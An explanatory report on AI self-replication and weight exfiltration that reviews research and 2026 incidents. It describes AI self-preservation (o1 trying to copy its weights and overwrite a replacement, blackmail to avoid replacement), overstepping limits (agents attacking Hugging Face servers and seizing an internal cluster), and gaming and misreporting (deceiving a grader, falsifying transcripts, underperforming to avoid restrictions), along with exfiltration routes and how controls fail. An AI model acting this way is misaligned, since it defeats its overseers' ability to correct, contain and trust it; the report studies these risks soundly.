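# Self-propagation and exfiltration risks of AI systems operating without human assistance

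## What counts as human help, and what it means not to need it

Self-propagation occurs when a program puts a working copy of itself on another machine and that copy goes on to make more. Computer worms have done this for decades. AI safety researchers ask whether AI systems could do it too, perhaps after leaving the computers of the company that built them. Leaving might involve exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of a model's files from where the company keeps them. The worry is that the company could not switch off or retrain copies on other people's machines, as it can when a system misbehaves on machines it owns or rents.

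How long such copies could last depends largely on how much they need people. "Without human assistance" covers several different claims. An AI system might need nobody to tell it what to do but still need a hosting company to accept its payments. It might need neither and still shut down soon after power station staff stopped working. *Human dependence* means the degree to which an AI system needs people, whether or not those people know it, to keep running, spread or reach its aims.

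### Weights, agents and misalignment

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training, which needs the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the model is in effect a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough *compute* (the processors and memory on which models run) can run it. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a stolen or escaped copy could be useful to someone who could not have trained the original.

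Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an *open-weight model*. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. A program that relies on one of these closed models still depends on people, because it has to send each request to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse it. The developer can't refuse requests to a downloaded model.

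A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "scaffolding"). Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the harness prompts the model for a next step, carries out the step, returns the result to the model and prompts it again. The model and harness together make an *agent*, a system that can take actions over many steps.

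An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen when its training target is badly chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system can also learn the wrong goal from sound data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither example involves malice or an escaped system. Misalignment concerns a system's aims, which are a separate matter from where it runs and who can stop it.

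"Rogue" is a looser word. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) calls an autonomous AI system potentially rogue if it could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. Journalists in 2026 used the word for agents that broke rules during tests. From here on, a *rogue agent* means one that runs outside the control of any person or organisation. It need not be misaligned, since somebody could release an agent with instructions to spread and then give up control of it. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) sorts the incidents and fears into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and the infiltration of organisations from inside. As of October 2026, Sourbut considered the first two to have already happened and the other two to be hypothetical. Only full escape would clearly produce a rogue agent in the narrow sense.

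### Four kinds of help

This report sorts helpers by what they supply and how much they know, because these largely determine who could withdraw the help and how. The categories are the report's own, and others are possible.

*Direction* comes from whoever starts the system, sets its goal or tells it what to do next. Someone may give it with bad intent or without foreseeing the consequences. Bengio's essay describes both a person who builds a destructive system on purpose and a company that gives its agents more autonomy to beat its competitors. After the start, an agent may need little further direction. It may receive its goal in a single sentence and work out the rest. Bengio points out that autonomy can arise this way, as a system forms subgoals to reach a goal that people set.

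In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, treats this and similar incidents as steps towards loss of control, and stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) objected to such language, saying that in another incident Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because people can contribute by starting an agent without approving what it does.

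*Knowing help* comes from people who supply machines, money or access and understand what they are supporting. Much of it is ordinary business, such as a company hosting its own product. The scenarios that worry researchers involve an accomplice, such as an employee who copies files out for the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists motives that might lead someone to turn an AI system against human control: malice, a belief that less human control would be good, or an emotional attachment that makes the person want the system's restrictions removed. It adds that nobody knows how common these motives are. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, allows that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building infrastructure for them. People who are coerced count as knowing helpers because they understand what they are supporting, but they may defect at the first chance.

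*Unwitting help* comes from people who don't know what they are helping. A cloud company may rent a server to an AI it takes for a human, a payment service may move the money, or the owner of a badly secured laptop may not notice that an AI is using its processor. In the British tests, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the agents tried to trick people into inserting malicious code into an open-source software project. Fortune reports that they also created fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done. According to Scientific American, most of this behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple of actions came from one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

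The Mythos agent never completed the exercise in any run where it misbehaved. According to an explanation in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), this was due to a mix of human vigilance, the online platforms' defences and the agent running out of tokens, the units of text by which companies meter a model's use. The agent therefore still needed people in at least two ways. It needed help that it tried to get by deception, which people and platforms withheld, and it needed tokens, which the testers had presumably limited.

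Identity checks work against unwitting help in particular, because they require the helper to find out who the customer is. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed cloud firms' identity checks as a step that models could not reliably get past.

*Upkeep* is the work of the people who keep power stations, networks, chip factories and data centres running. They support every program alike and mostly know nothing about any of them. Unlike unwitting help, upkeep is hard to withdraw from a single system. A cloud firm can close one account, but a grid operator cannot cut power to one agent without cutting it to the other programs in the same building. AI systems therefore depend on upkeep more than on any other human help, but withdrawing it would be the hardest way to stop just one of them.

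### Losing one kind and keeping the others

A system can operate without human direction and still depend on people to host it. Dependence on each kind of help also varies in degree. An agent that needs a person once a month depends on people less than one that needs a person every hour. An agent that could rent servers from any of a hundred hosting companies depends on the hosting industry but not on any one company, so it could lose one account with little disruption.

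Rules that mention human help have to account for this. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) cite a red line that an international group of scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without "explicit human approval and assistance". Approval and assistance can occur separately. A manager might approve a training run that no person works on, and an engineer deceived by an agent might do a lot of work without approving anything. Even upkeep, which looks like the most clear-cut of the four, may become hard to judge. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered tasks in the production of AI and nobody can be sure how irreplaceable those people are.

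The table applies the four kinds to five cases. It records the help each system needs to carry on, leaving aside that people built them all.

| Case | Direction | Knowing help | Unwitting help | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes, at every exchange | Yes: the operator hosts it and pays | Little or none | Yes |
| Ordinary computer worm | Only at release | None | Yes: owners of infected machines | Yes |
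| Agent told by a researcher to copy itself | Yes: the instruction | Yes: the researcher supplies machines and access | None in a closed test | Yes |
| Rogue agent that rents servers | None any longer | Possible but not necessary | Yes: cloud firms, payment services, customers | Yes |
| Self-sufficient AI population | None | None | None | None |

The worm's row is nearly the same as the rogue agent's, although a worm is a short program with almost no intelligence. Operating without direction or accomplices is therefore not new and doesn't require advanced AI. The two differ in how they respond when people withdraw their help. Once the owners of the machines repair the flaw that a typical worm exploits, it can no longer spread, because its code contains no other way in. A capable agent could look for another way in, find a new host, or try to persuade someone to help. Evaluators include this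 ability to adjust in the term *autonomous replication and adaptation*, which means the ability to gain resources, make copies and adapt to obstacles without human help. A worm can replicate but has very little ability to adapt. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, credits the concept to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The agent in the researcher's experiment needs more human help than the worm does, even though copying a large model is technically harder. Most replication tests have this form. Success in one shows that a system can carry out certain steps when a person asks for them and provides the setting, but it is at best partial evidence of how the system would do without that person.

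Only the last row lists nothing under upkeep. Cotra's term "self-sufficient AI" means AI systems and machinery that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. This is a far stronger condition than independence from any particular person, and Cotra says today's systems do not meet it. A system could be dangerous without meeting it. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

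### Ability, inclination and opportunity

A system that could manage without human help may still show no tendency to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes three conditions for loss of control: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the chance. Propensity here means a pattern of behaviour, roughly how often a system takes such steps when it is able to, and does not imply consciousness or wishes.

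Opportunity depends on the people who deploy the system. The same report breaks it down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or moving weights out, even if the same model runs both. Cotra makes a similar point about whole industries. AI systems might be able to run power stations by operating robots but still depend on people because people had kept those jobs.

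When a researcher tells an agent to copy itself, the experiment measures only ability, because the instruction takes the place of inclination. Inclination shows only in what an agent does without being asked. Meyer's *When AI Goes Rogue* gives a small, secondhand example. An engineer named Dan Botero built an agent called Fabrius and gave it wide latitude. Without being asked, it tried to set up a company. It needed a Social Security number to do this and asked Botero for his, but he declined. Fabrius had the inclination and some opportunity, but it still needed a number that only a person could supply.

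Newport argues that a system able to spread itself need not be inclined to do so. He writes that Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the game-playing system Cicero all work well with no fear of rogue activity, and he blames the problem on using language models to make plans. These examples are weak evidence for his argument. AlphaFold, for instance, has neither the ability nor the inclination to rent servers, so its record cannot show how a system with that ability would behave. A better test would take agents that have already copied themselves on request, give them the same access and an unrelated task, and count how often they copy themselves again.

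An AI system could copy itself as a means to an ordinary assignment, so it would be a mistake to look only for something like a survival instinct. A system given a harmless goal may still choose harmful steps toward it. One of Bengio's examples is an AI that sets out to gain more computing power because this would help with the task people gave it. The agents in the British tests were likewise trying to finish an exercise.

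Opinions on how far current models already combine the three conditions have shifted quickly. According to a summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a study led by METR concluded in 2026 that models inside four leading AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". Testing for this is difficult because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would elsewhere. Tests can also understate what models are able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use, so a failed attempt at self-copying is not firm evidence that a model is unable to do it.

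## Exfiltration: how a model could leave its developer's control

Newspapers usually say an AI has "escaped" when an agent gets out of a test environment, which happened more than once in 2026. Exfiltration is narrower, because the model's weights have to leave the developer's control. Researchers call it *self-exfiltration* when the model itself causes this.

### What leaves when an agent gets out

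Developers usually spread an agent over several computers. A comment on the LessWrong post *But have the weights left the server* quotes an explanation of this setup by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems. One server holds the weights and runs the model, another runs the harness, and a third executes whatever code the agent writes. Shlegeris thinks these are almost surely logically separate computers, and probably separate physical machines too.

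The third computer is normally a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual machine where an agent can run code without affecting anything else. When an agent breaks out of a sandbox, its commands take effect where the developer did not want them to. The weights are still on the first server, which has to compute every further step the agent takes.

Sourbut's four categories of rogue activity include breaking out, which means getting out of a test environment, and breaking in, which means entering a system that belongs to someone else. An agent can do both and still be stopped if the developer notices, because switching off the server that holds the weights stops the agent. Full escape requires computing power that the developer can't switch off. The most obvious source would be someone else's hardware running the exfiltrated weights.

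Sourbut's remaining category, infiltration from inside, resembles what Shlegeris calls a rogue *internal* deployment in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), where the model does unauthorised work on the developer's own machines. In a rogue *external* deployment, someone or something moves the weights out of the data centre and runs them elsewhere with their safety training removed. Shlegeris thought people underrated the internal kind. It is more practical for a misaligned model in some ways, because no enormous file has to cross the network boundary and the right hardware is already there. However, the model would depend entirely on the company's unwitting support, and would lose it once someone noticed the activity in the logs.

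METR's 2026 study of four AI companies found that models could start minimal deployments of this kind, and it also gives an idea of how long they might last. Wiblin reports that David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found overly broad permissions and gaps in monitoring. Rein also found that the models were still too bad at important parts of the job to do meaningful damage.

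Another commenter on the LessWrong post raises an in-between case, in which the harness might leave while the weights stay. An agent's software could run on an outside machine and keep sending requests to the developer's servers through an account that the developer had not connected with it. The agent would still need those servers to answer every request. Checking only whether weights have left would therefore miss this case.

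### Who has to help the weights out

In an *outside theft*, people break into the developer's systems and copy the model file. They direct the theft, supply the skill, and afterwards provide the computers to run the model. They don't need a knowing accomplice at the developer, though a careless employee may help them without realising it. The stolen model has a new owner who presumably wants to use it, so it is not yet a rogue agent. It could become one if the thieves lost control of it, and they would probably be worse at supervising it than the developer. If AI systems (not necessarily the model being stolen) could carry out the theft without human experts, the supply of skilled hackers would no longer limit the number of attempts.

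A *leak by an insider* requires one knowing helper with the right access. Companies can make this less likely by vetting employees, requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions and threatening prosecution. Most of these measures work because employees have careers and liberty to lose. An AI agent that does an engineer's job may have an engineer's permissions but neither of these things to lose, so a company that replaces employees with agents loses much of its deterrence. It keeps its technical controls, and second approvals still work if a person gives them. An AI system might also recruit a human insider. One of the LessWrong commenters suggests that such systems could look for human defectors or offer themselves to a foreign government.

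*Deliberate open release* has the same effect on control as exfiltration, because no one can recall the weights once strangers have downloaded them. It isn't exfiltration, though, because the developer authorises it. The helpers are the managers who approve the release, the platform that hosts the file and everyone who runs a copy. They know it is an AI model, but they may not know that it is misaligned.

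In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke considers what would happen if an agent published its own weights without approval. The copies would not remember escaping, but Goedecke argues that they would tend to think like the original, because models seem to have a personality that survives a change of instructions. Unlike a model that has to hide, a popular published model would not need to find its own hardware, because thousands of people would choose to run it on theirs. But those people would also set the copies' tasks, and could retrain them or switch them off. Goedecke acknowledges that the copies might share no goal and never coordinate. I expect such a release would produce many copies controlled by many people rather than one rogue agent, though a few copies might later escape that control.

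The remaining case is *self-exfiltration*, the subject of an early essay by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). Leike lists worrying abilities that researchers had recently begun to measure, including replication, persuasion and the discovery of security flaws. A model might use either of the last two to get its weights moved, by persuading a person to move them or by defeating the computer security itself. If it persuaded an employee, the case would also be an insider leak, and the company's precautions against leaks would apply. If it acted without human help, the weights could leave without any human having decided to move them. Investigators would have no accomplice to find, and the company would have to rely on controls that work regardless of who or what is moving the file.

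Even then, the file has to reach a machine that somebody owns and pays for. Later sections cover the separate problems of copying onto new machines and earning money after an escape.

### The size of the file and the machines to run it

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would have a file of one terabyte, or a thousand gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours, assuming nobody limited the transfer or noticed it.

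Developers can limit how much data leaves their servers. A LessWrong commenter mentions such caps among the measures that AI companies use to protect weights. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, transferring one terabyte of weights would take a thousand days. A cap works without identifying who is behind the transfer, so it slows a thief, an employee and a model equally. But it has to leave room for the answers the servers send to customers, which add up to a lot of data for a popular model.

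The second obstacle is running the model. A large model works at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Holding a terabyte of weights would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, connected by very fast links, and the text that the model is working on would need additional memory. A hijacked laptop does not have enough memory for this. Data centres have suitable machines, but their owners charge for them and tend to notice when they are in use.

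Compression can shrink the file, usually with some loss of quality, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer weights. Size therefore protects the largest models of the day better than it protects any given level of ability, which fits into smaller files over time. Small models are easy to move and host, but so far they have also been less able to arrange their own transfer and hosting.

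### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents getting out of a test environment happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

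The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters, called the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and switched off certain safeguards to see the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

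Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. On July 8 one of them, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help in a shared internal service where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By July 13 about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with some acting as coordinators, and developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans. After some agents accidentally impersonated others, the agents began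 signing messages cryptographically. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and that later directed hundreds of others.

They wanted a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So they tried to deceive the grader. To do that, they needed to know how it worked, and some of them hoped to find clues in data from earlier test runs on Hugging Face.

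On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board during this period. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took four private code repositories, credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

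The agents had been wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not read the record of their work, so they could have submitted the flags on the first evening and received full marks.

The investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. For about 60%, understanding the grader seemed to be the main motive. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

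None of the motives in that list is a wish to leave OpenAI or to keep existing, and some of what the agents did is hard to reconcile with such a wish. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would produce information that helped the others. One agent with a large unspent budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

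This is only partly reassuring, because agents willing to attack Hugging Face for a test score might also move weights if they came to believe that doing so would raise the score. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but only a few stopped. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

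The attack needed no accomplices and no human direction beyond the original task, but it depended on resources that others unwittingly provided. The agents used credentials that users had left exposed, and they took over an application belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. Most of all, they depended on OpenAI's computers, which ran every step of their reasoning. OpenAI could have cut off that access much sooner. It acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. It also says that on June 27, staff who responded to a security alert advised that there was no need to stop the test run. The company connected its agents with the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

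### Whether any weights left

There is no public evidence that they did. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter, because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach. In its August summary, OpenAI reported no loss of weights but did not expressly rule one out. OpenAI said that by July 23 it had shut down the work involving that family of research models and locked down their weights, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down six days later.

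*But have the weights left the server* argues that whenever an AI system gets out of a sandbox, the developer should have to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere, however unlikely that seems. Several commenters thought the demand odd, since nothing suggested a breach involving weights. They pointed out that the servers holding the weights are probably separate from the ones where agents run code, and that OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to guard the weights.

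The separation argument is good, but later events weakened it somewhat. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI and reached some of the credentials the company kept in the cloud. The agents' records are also not perfectly reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions or results that agents had deliberately falsified. Every case they found was a small test of the technique.

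I think it is unlikely that the agents took any model weights. They were after something else, and the weights would have been a very large file. A one-terabyte model would be almost 1,400 times the size of one private file they did take, which was 731 megabytes. However, this judgement depends on assumptions about OpenAI's internal network that outsiders cannot check. Network records that the agents could not have altered would be better evidence than anything in their transcripts, and OpenAI could let an independent auditor examine those records.

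### Whether models try to leave

Testers have been giving models opportunities to exfiltrate themselves since at least 2024. Willison relays an early result in *OpenAI o1 System Card*. OpenAI's o1 model came across memos, supposedly by its developers, that described it as misaligned and said a new model would replace it. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to exfiltrate what appeared to be its weights and overwrite the new model.

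To get that number, the testers first gave the model a goal and then stressed it with the words "Nothing else matters," as the blogger Zvi explains in *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*. They were checking whether a model could recognise its own preservation as a means to its goal, not estimating how often it would act that way in ordinary use. Nobody told o1 to copy itself, and a customer could plausibly write a similarly emphatic instruction, though it is fair to call the scenario contrived.

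Later tests put models under more realistic pressure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model attempted to escape when Anthropic subjected it to simulated threats. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests in which the company placed 16 models from several developers in fictional firms, with harmless business goals and access to email. Anthropic then threatened the models with replacement or changed the firm's direction so that it conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour in at least some cases, including blackmail, when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. This gives some support to the idea that a model may resist being replaced, but it is weaker evidence about exfiltration, which takes technical skills that writing a threatening email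 does not.

More recent figures cover less serious breaches. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported, Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

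The tests by the UK's AI Security Institute used the real internet, so the agents had no need to break out. Scientific American reports that agents took 19 actions beyond the intended scope, across 10 of 122 runs. Some of these actions left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so part of an agent's work outlasted its run, although this is not exfiltration.

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI also gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model would need internet access to send its weights elsewhere, but also to look up an answer, which is roughly what the agents in July were doing. The event alone does not show which the model was trying to do. The pause shows more about OpenAI, which after July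 treated a limited breach as a reason to halt its most important work.

Tests like these are good at showing that a behaviour can happen, since one clear attempt is enough. Even rare attempts matter when a company runs thousands of agents. At a rate of 2%, ten thousand runs would include about two hundred attempts. The tests are much worse at ruling a behaviour out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed, which led the company to suspend access.

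The rates also depend heavily on the software harness and instructions a model runs with. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This is good news for customers but less reassuring about exfiltration, because a copy of the weights on someone else's machine would not include the harness. The behaviour of the bare model would be the better guide to what such a copy might do, but companies have less commercial reason to measure it.

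## Self-replication: what counts as a copy and what tests have shown

A model does not have to escape from its developer to copy itself, because an agent running on an open-weight model often has the weights on the same machine. Since December 2024, several research groups have asked agents to make copies of themselves. The groups described their successes in similar terms, although in one case the agents duplicated small program files and in another they broke into servers and set up working models there.

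### Three levels of copying

A *file copy* is a duplicate of the files that make up a system. It does nothing until a person or program starts it. Any program with permission to read its own files can make one, and backup software makes them routinely.

A *running copy* works by itself. For an agent, this means that its model and harness both keep running when the original stops. Two copies on one computer both stop when its owner unplugs it, so the cases that worry researchers involve a second machine.

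A *reproducing copy* is a running copy that can make further running copies. If the copies lack this ability, their number grows only as fast as the original can make them, and stopping the original ends the growth. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) borrows this condition from evolutionary biology, which measures fitness by the number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. Hintze bred tiny language models that reproduced by writing out a program to build and train a successor. In one case, an error of a few letters made the program save the finished successor under the wrong file name. The next step of the cycle looked for it under the old name, and that lineage ended.

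A test can reach any of these levels with a lot of human help or a little. People may supply the instruction to copy, the tools (the harness and the software it can call on), the target (a machine to receive the copy, and perhaps a way into it) and the weights. Requiring a self-replicating system to get nothing from outside would be too strict. As Hintze points out, no known organism meets that standard, and a virus relies entirely on the metabolism of the cell it infects. The important question about human dependence is which of these four things a system could find for itself if people didn't provide them.

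### The Fudan studies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two agents had copied themselves from start to finish. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built one agent on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both open-weight models with a little over 70 billion weights. They ran ten trials with each agent, telling it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. The Llama agent succeeded in five trials and the Qwen agent in nine, and neither ever refused.

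A run could take more than 30 steps, because the agent first had to work out which files and programs it consisted of. In some failed runs, the Llama agent started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model. In another, an agent suspected that its own model was blocking the copy and shut the model down, which ended the run.

The 50% and 90% success rates are for making a second copy on the same computer, which had eight data-centre chips. The researchers had earlier seen an agent copy itself to another computer over a local network, but they give no success rate for that. They also told agents to replicate and to pass the instruction on to their copies. In some runs the copy then copied itself, but they give no rate for this either. In another demonstration, a copy outlived the original because the researchers had added code that responded to a shutdown signal by telling the agent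 to copy itself first.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models ten times each. Eleven replicated themselves at least once. The best two, Mistral Large and a version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, succeeded in seven runs out of ten. A 14-billion-weight Qwen, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to do better (the correlation was about 0.69, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship).

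This study defined self-replication as an AI system making a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device "which it has access to". Providing that access in advance removed much of the difficulty. The task message gave the agent the address and passkey for a service that provides machines. The target was a *container*, an isolated compartment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same physical server as the agent and with a suitable chip already assigned to it. The agent's folder held its weights and the scripts for starting them. The researchers did add some obstacles, such as leaving necessary software off the installation list so that the agent had to notice what was missing. The agents' work was roughly what a junior system administrator does when moving a program to a new server, and about two-thirds of the models couldn't do it.

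A trial counted as a success once the copy answered a greeting, which shows that the copy was running. Pan and colleagues argue that a copy with the same functions could replicate again. This is probably true if someone has prepared the next machine equally well, and the replication chains from 2024 support it.

The first paper's title declared that AI had crossed a red line, and the argument that followed is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own, stronger models. Pan and colleagues thought those companies had failed to elicit their models' full capabilities, and complained that they had published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. Critics replied that the agents had done little more than copy files and start programs from a command line, and that METR's concept of autonomous replication requires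 a model to obtain its own money and computing power. Neither side disputed that the agents had produced a running copy at a person's request, on a machine that people had provided. The scientists' proposed red line concerned what AI systems do without human approval and assistance, so a test in which someone asks for the copy does not fit it well.

### Testing the parts separately

The Fudan team tested the whole process in an easy setting, whereas the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, separately tests the abilities an agent would need to replicate on the open internet. The institute sorted these abilities into four domains: obtaining the weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining money or compute, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and avoiding recapture. It designed 20 families of tasks containing 86 tasks, though another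 passage in its summary gives 65. In one family, which tests for a reproducing copy, an agent must set up copies of itself across a network of machines the testers supply, and a copy must then do the same.

The institute tested seven leading models, and none could complete every task. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest variants. A 50% score is easier to reach than it looks, because the scores measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%, or about one success in fifteen attempts.

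Models did best where the interface was well defined. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They were weakest at passing identity checks, which none of them managed, at setting up copies that would keep running reliably, and at extracting model weights past realistic defences. The institute expected better image generators to help models pass identity checks soon.

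A model that passed every component test might still be unable to replicate from start to finish. One reason is that the success rates multiply. An agent with a 50% chance at each of four necessary steps, and one try at each, completes all four one time in sixteen. If its chance at each step is 6.7%, it completes them about one time in 50,000. Outside a test, an agent could retry some steps, but a failed attempt to move weights might alert the security team, whereas a tester resets the machine after a failure. Each separate task also starts from a clean setup, while an agent working from beginning to end has to deal with any problems it created earlier. The institute states that success on all the components would not guarantee replication.

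It does conclude that a model which can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously "under the model we are considering". That qualification matters because an agent that breaks into somebody's server doesn't have to pay rent or pass an identity check, and an agent running on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights. Failures also need careful interpretation because some models claimed to have finished a task without having taken any action, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

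*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's finding that measured ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the underlying abilities were improving "only in controlled, simplified environments".

The word "self-replication" can also refer to much less. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for replication and another for persistence, and offers five tasks from the lower end. Eight models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task (65%). The most demanding copying task required an agent to place its own code in a neighbouring container. Seven of the eight models were closed, so their weights stayed on their developers' servers, and the containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for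 a large model. Success at this task therefore meant copying the agent's software, not the model's weights.

SOCK's overall score is a poor guide to which model replicates best. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks but came last, with 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two and shared first place with 52.76. The score also depends on speed, stealth and efficient use of computing resources, and one very slow task can lower it substantially. The number of completed tasks is a better measure of whether a model could do them at all.

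### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research published a study that required the agent to break into the target machine, a step the Fudan tests had left out. In each run, the researchers started an agent on one machine and gave it another to attack. The target ran a web application in which they had planted a single security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details, and then install a working model and harness on the target. The run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

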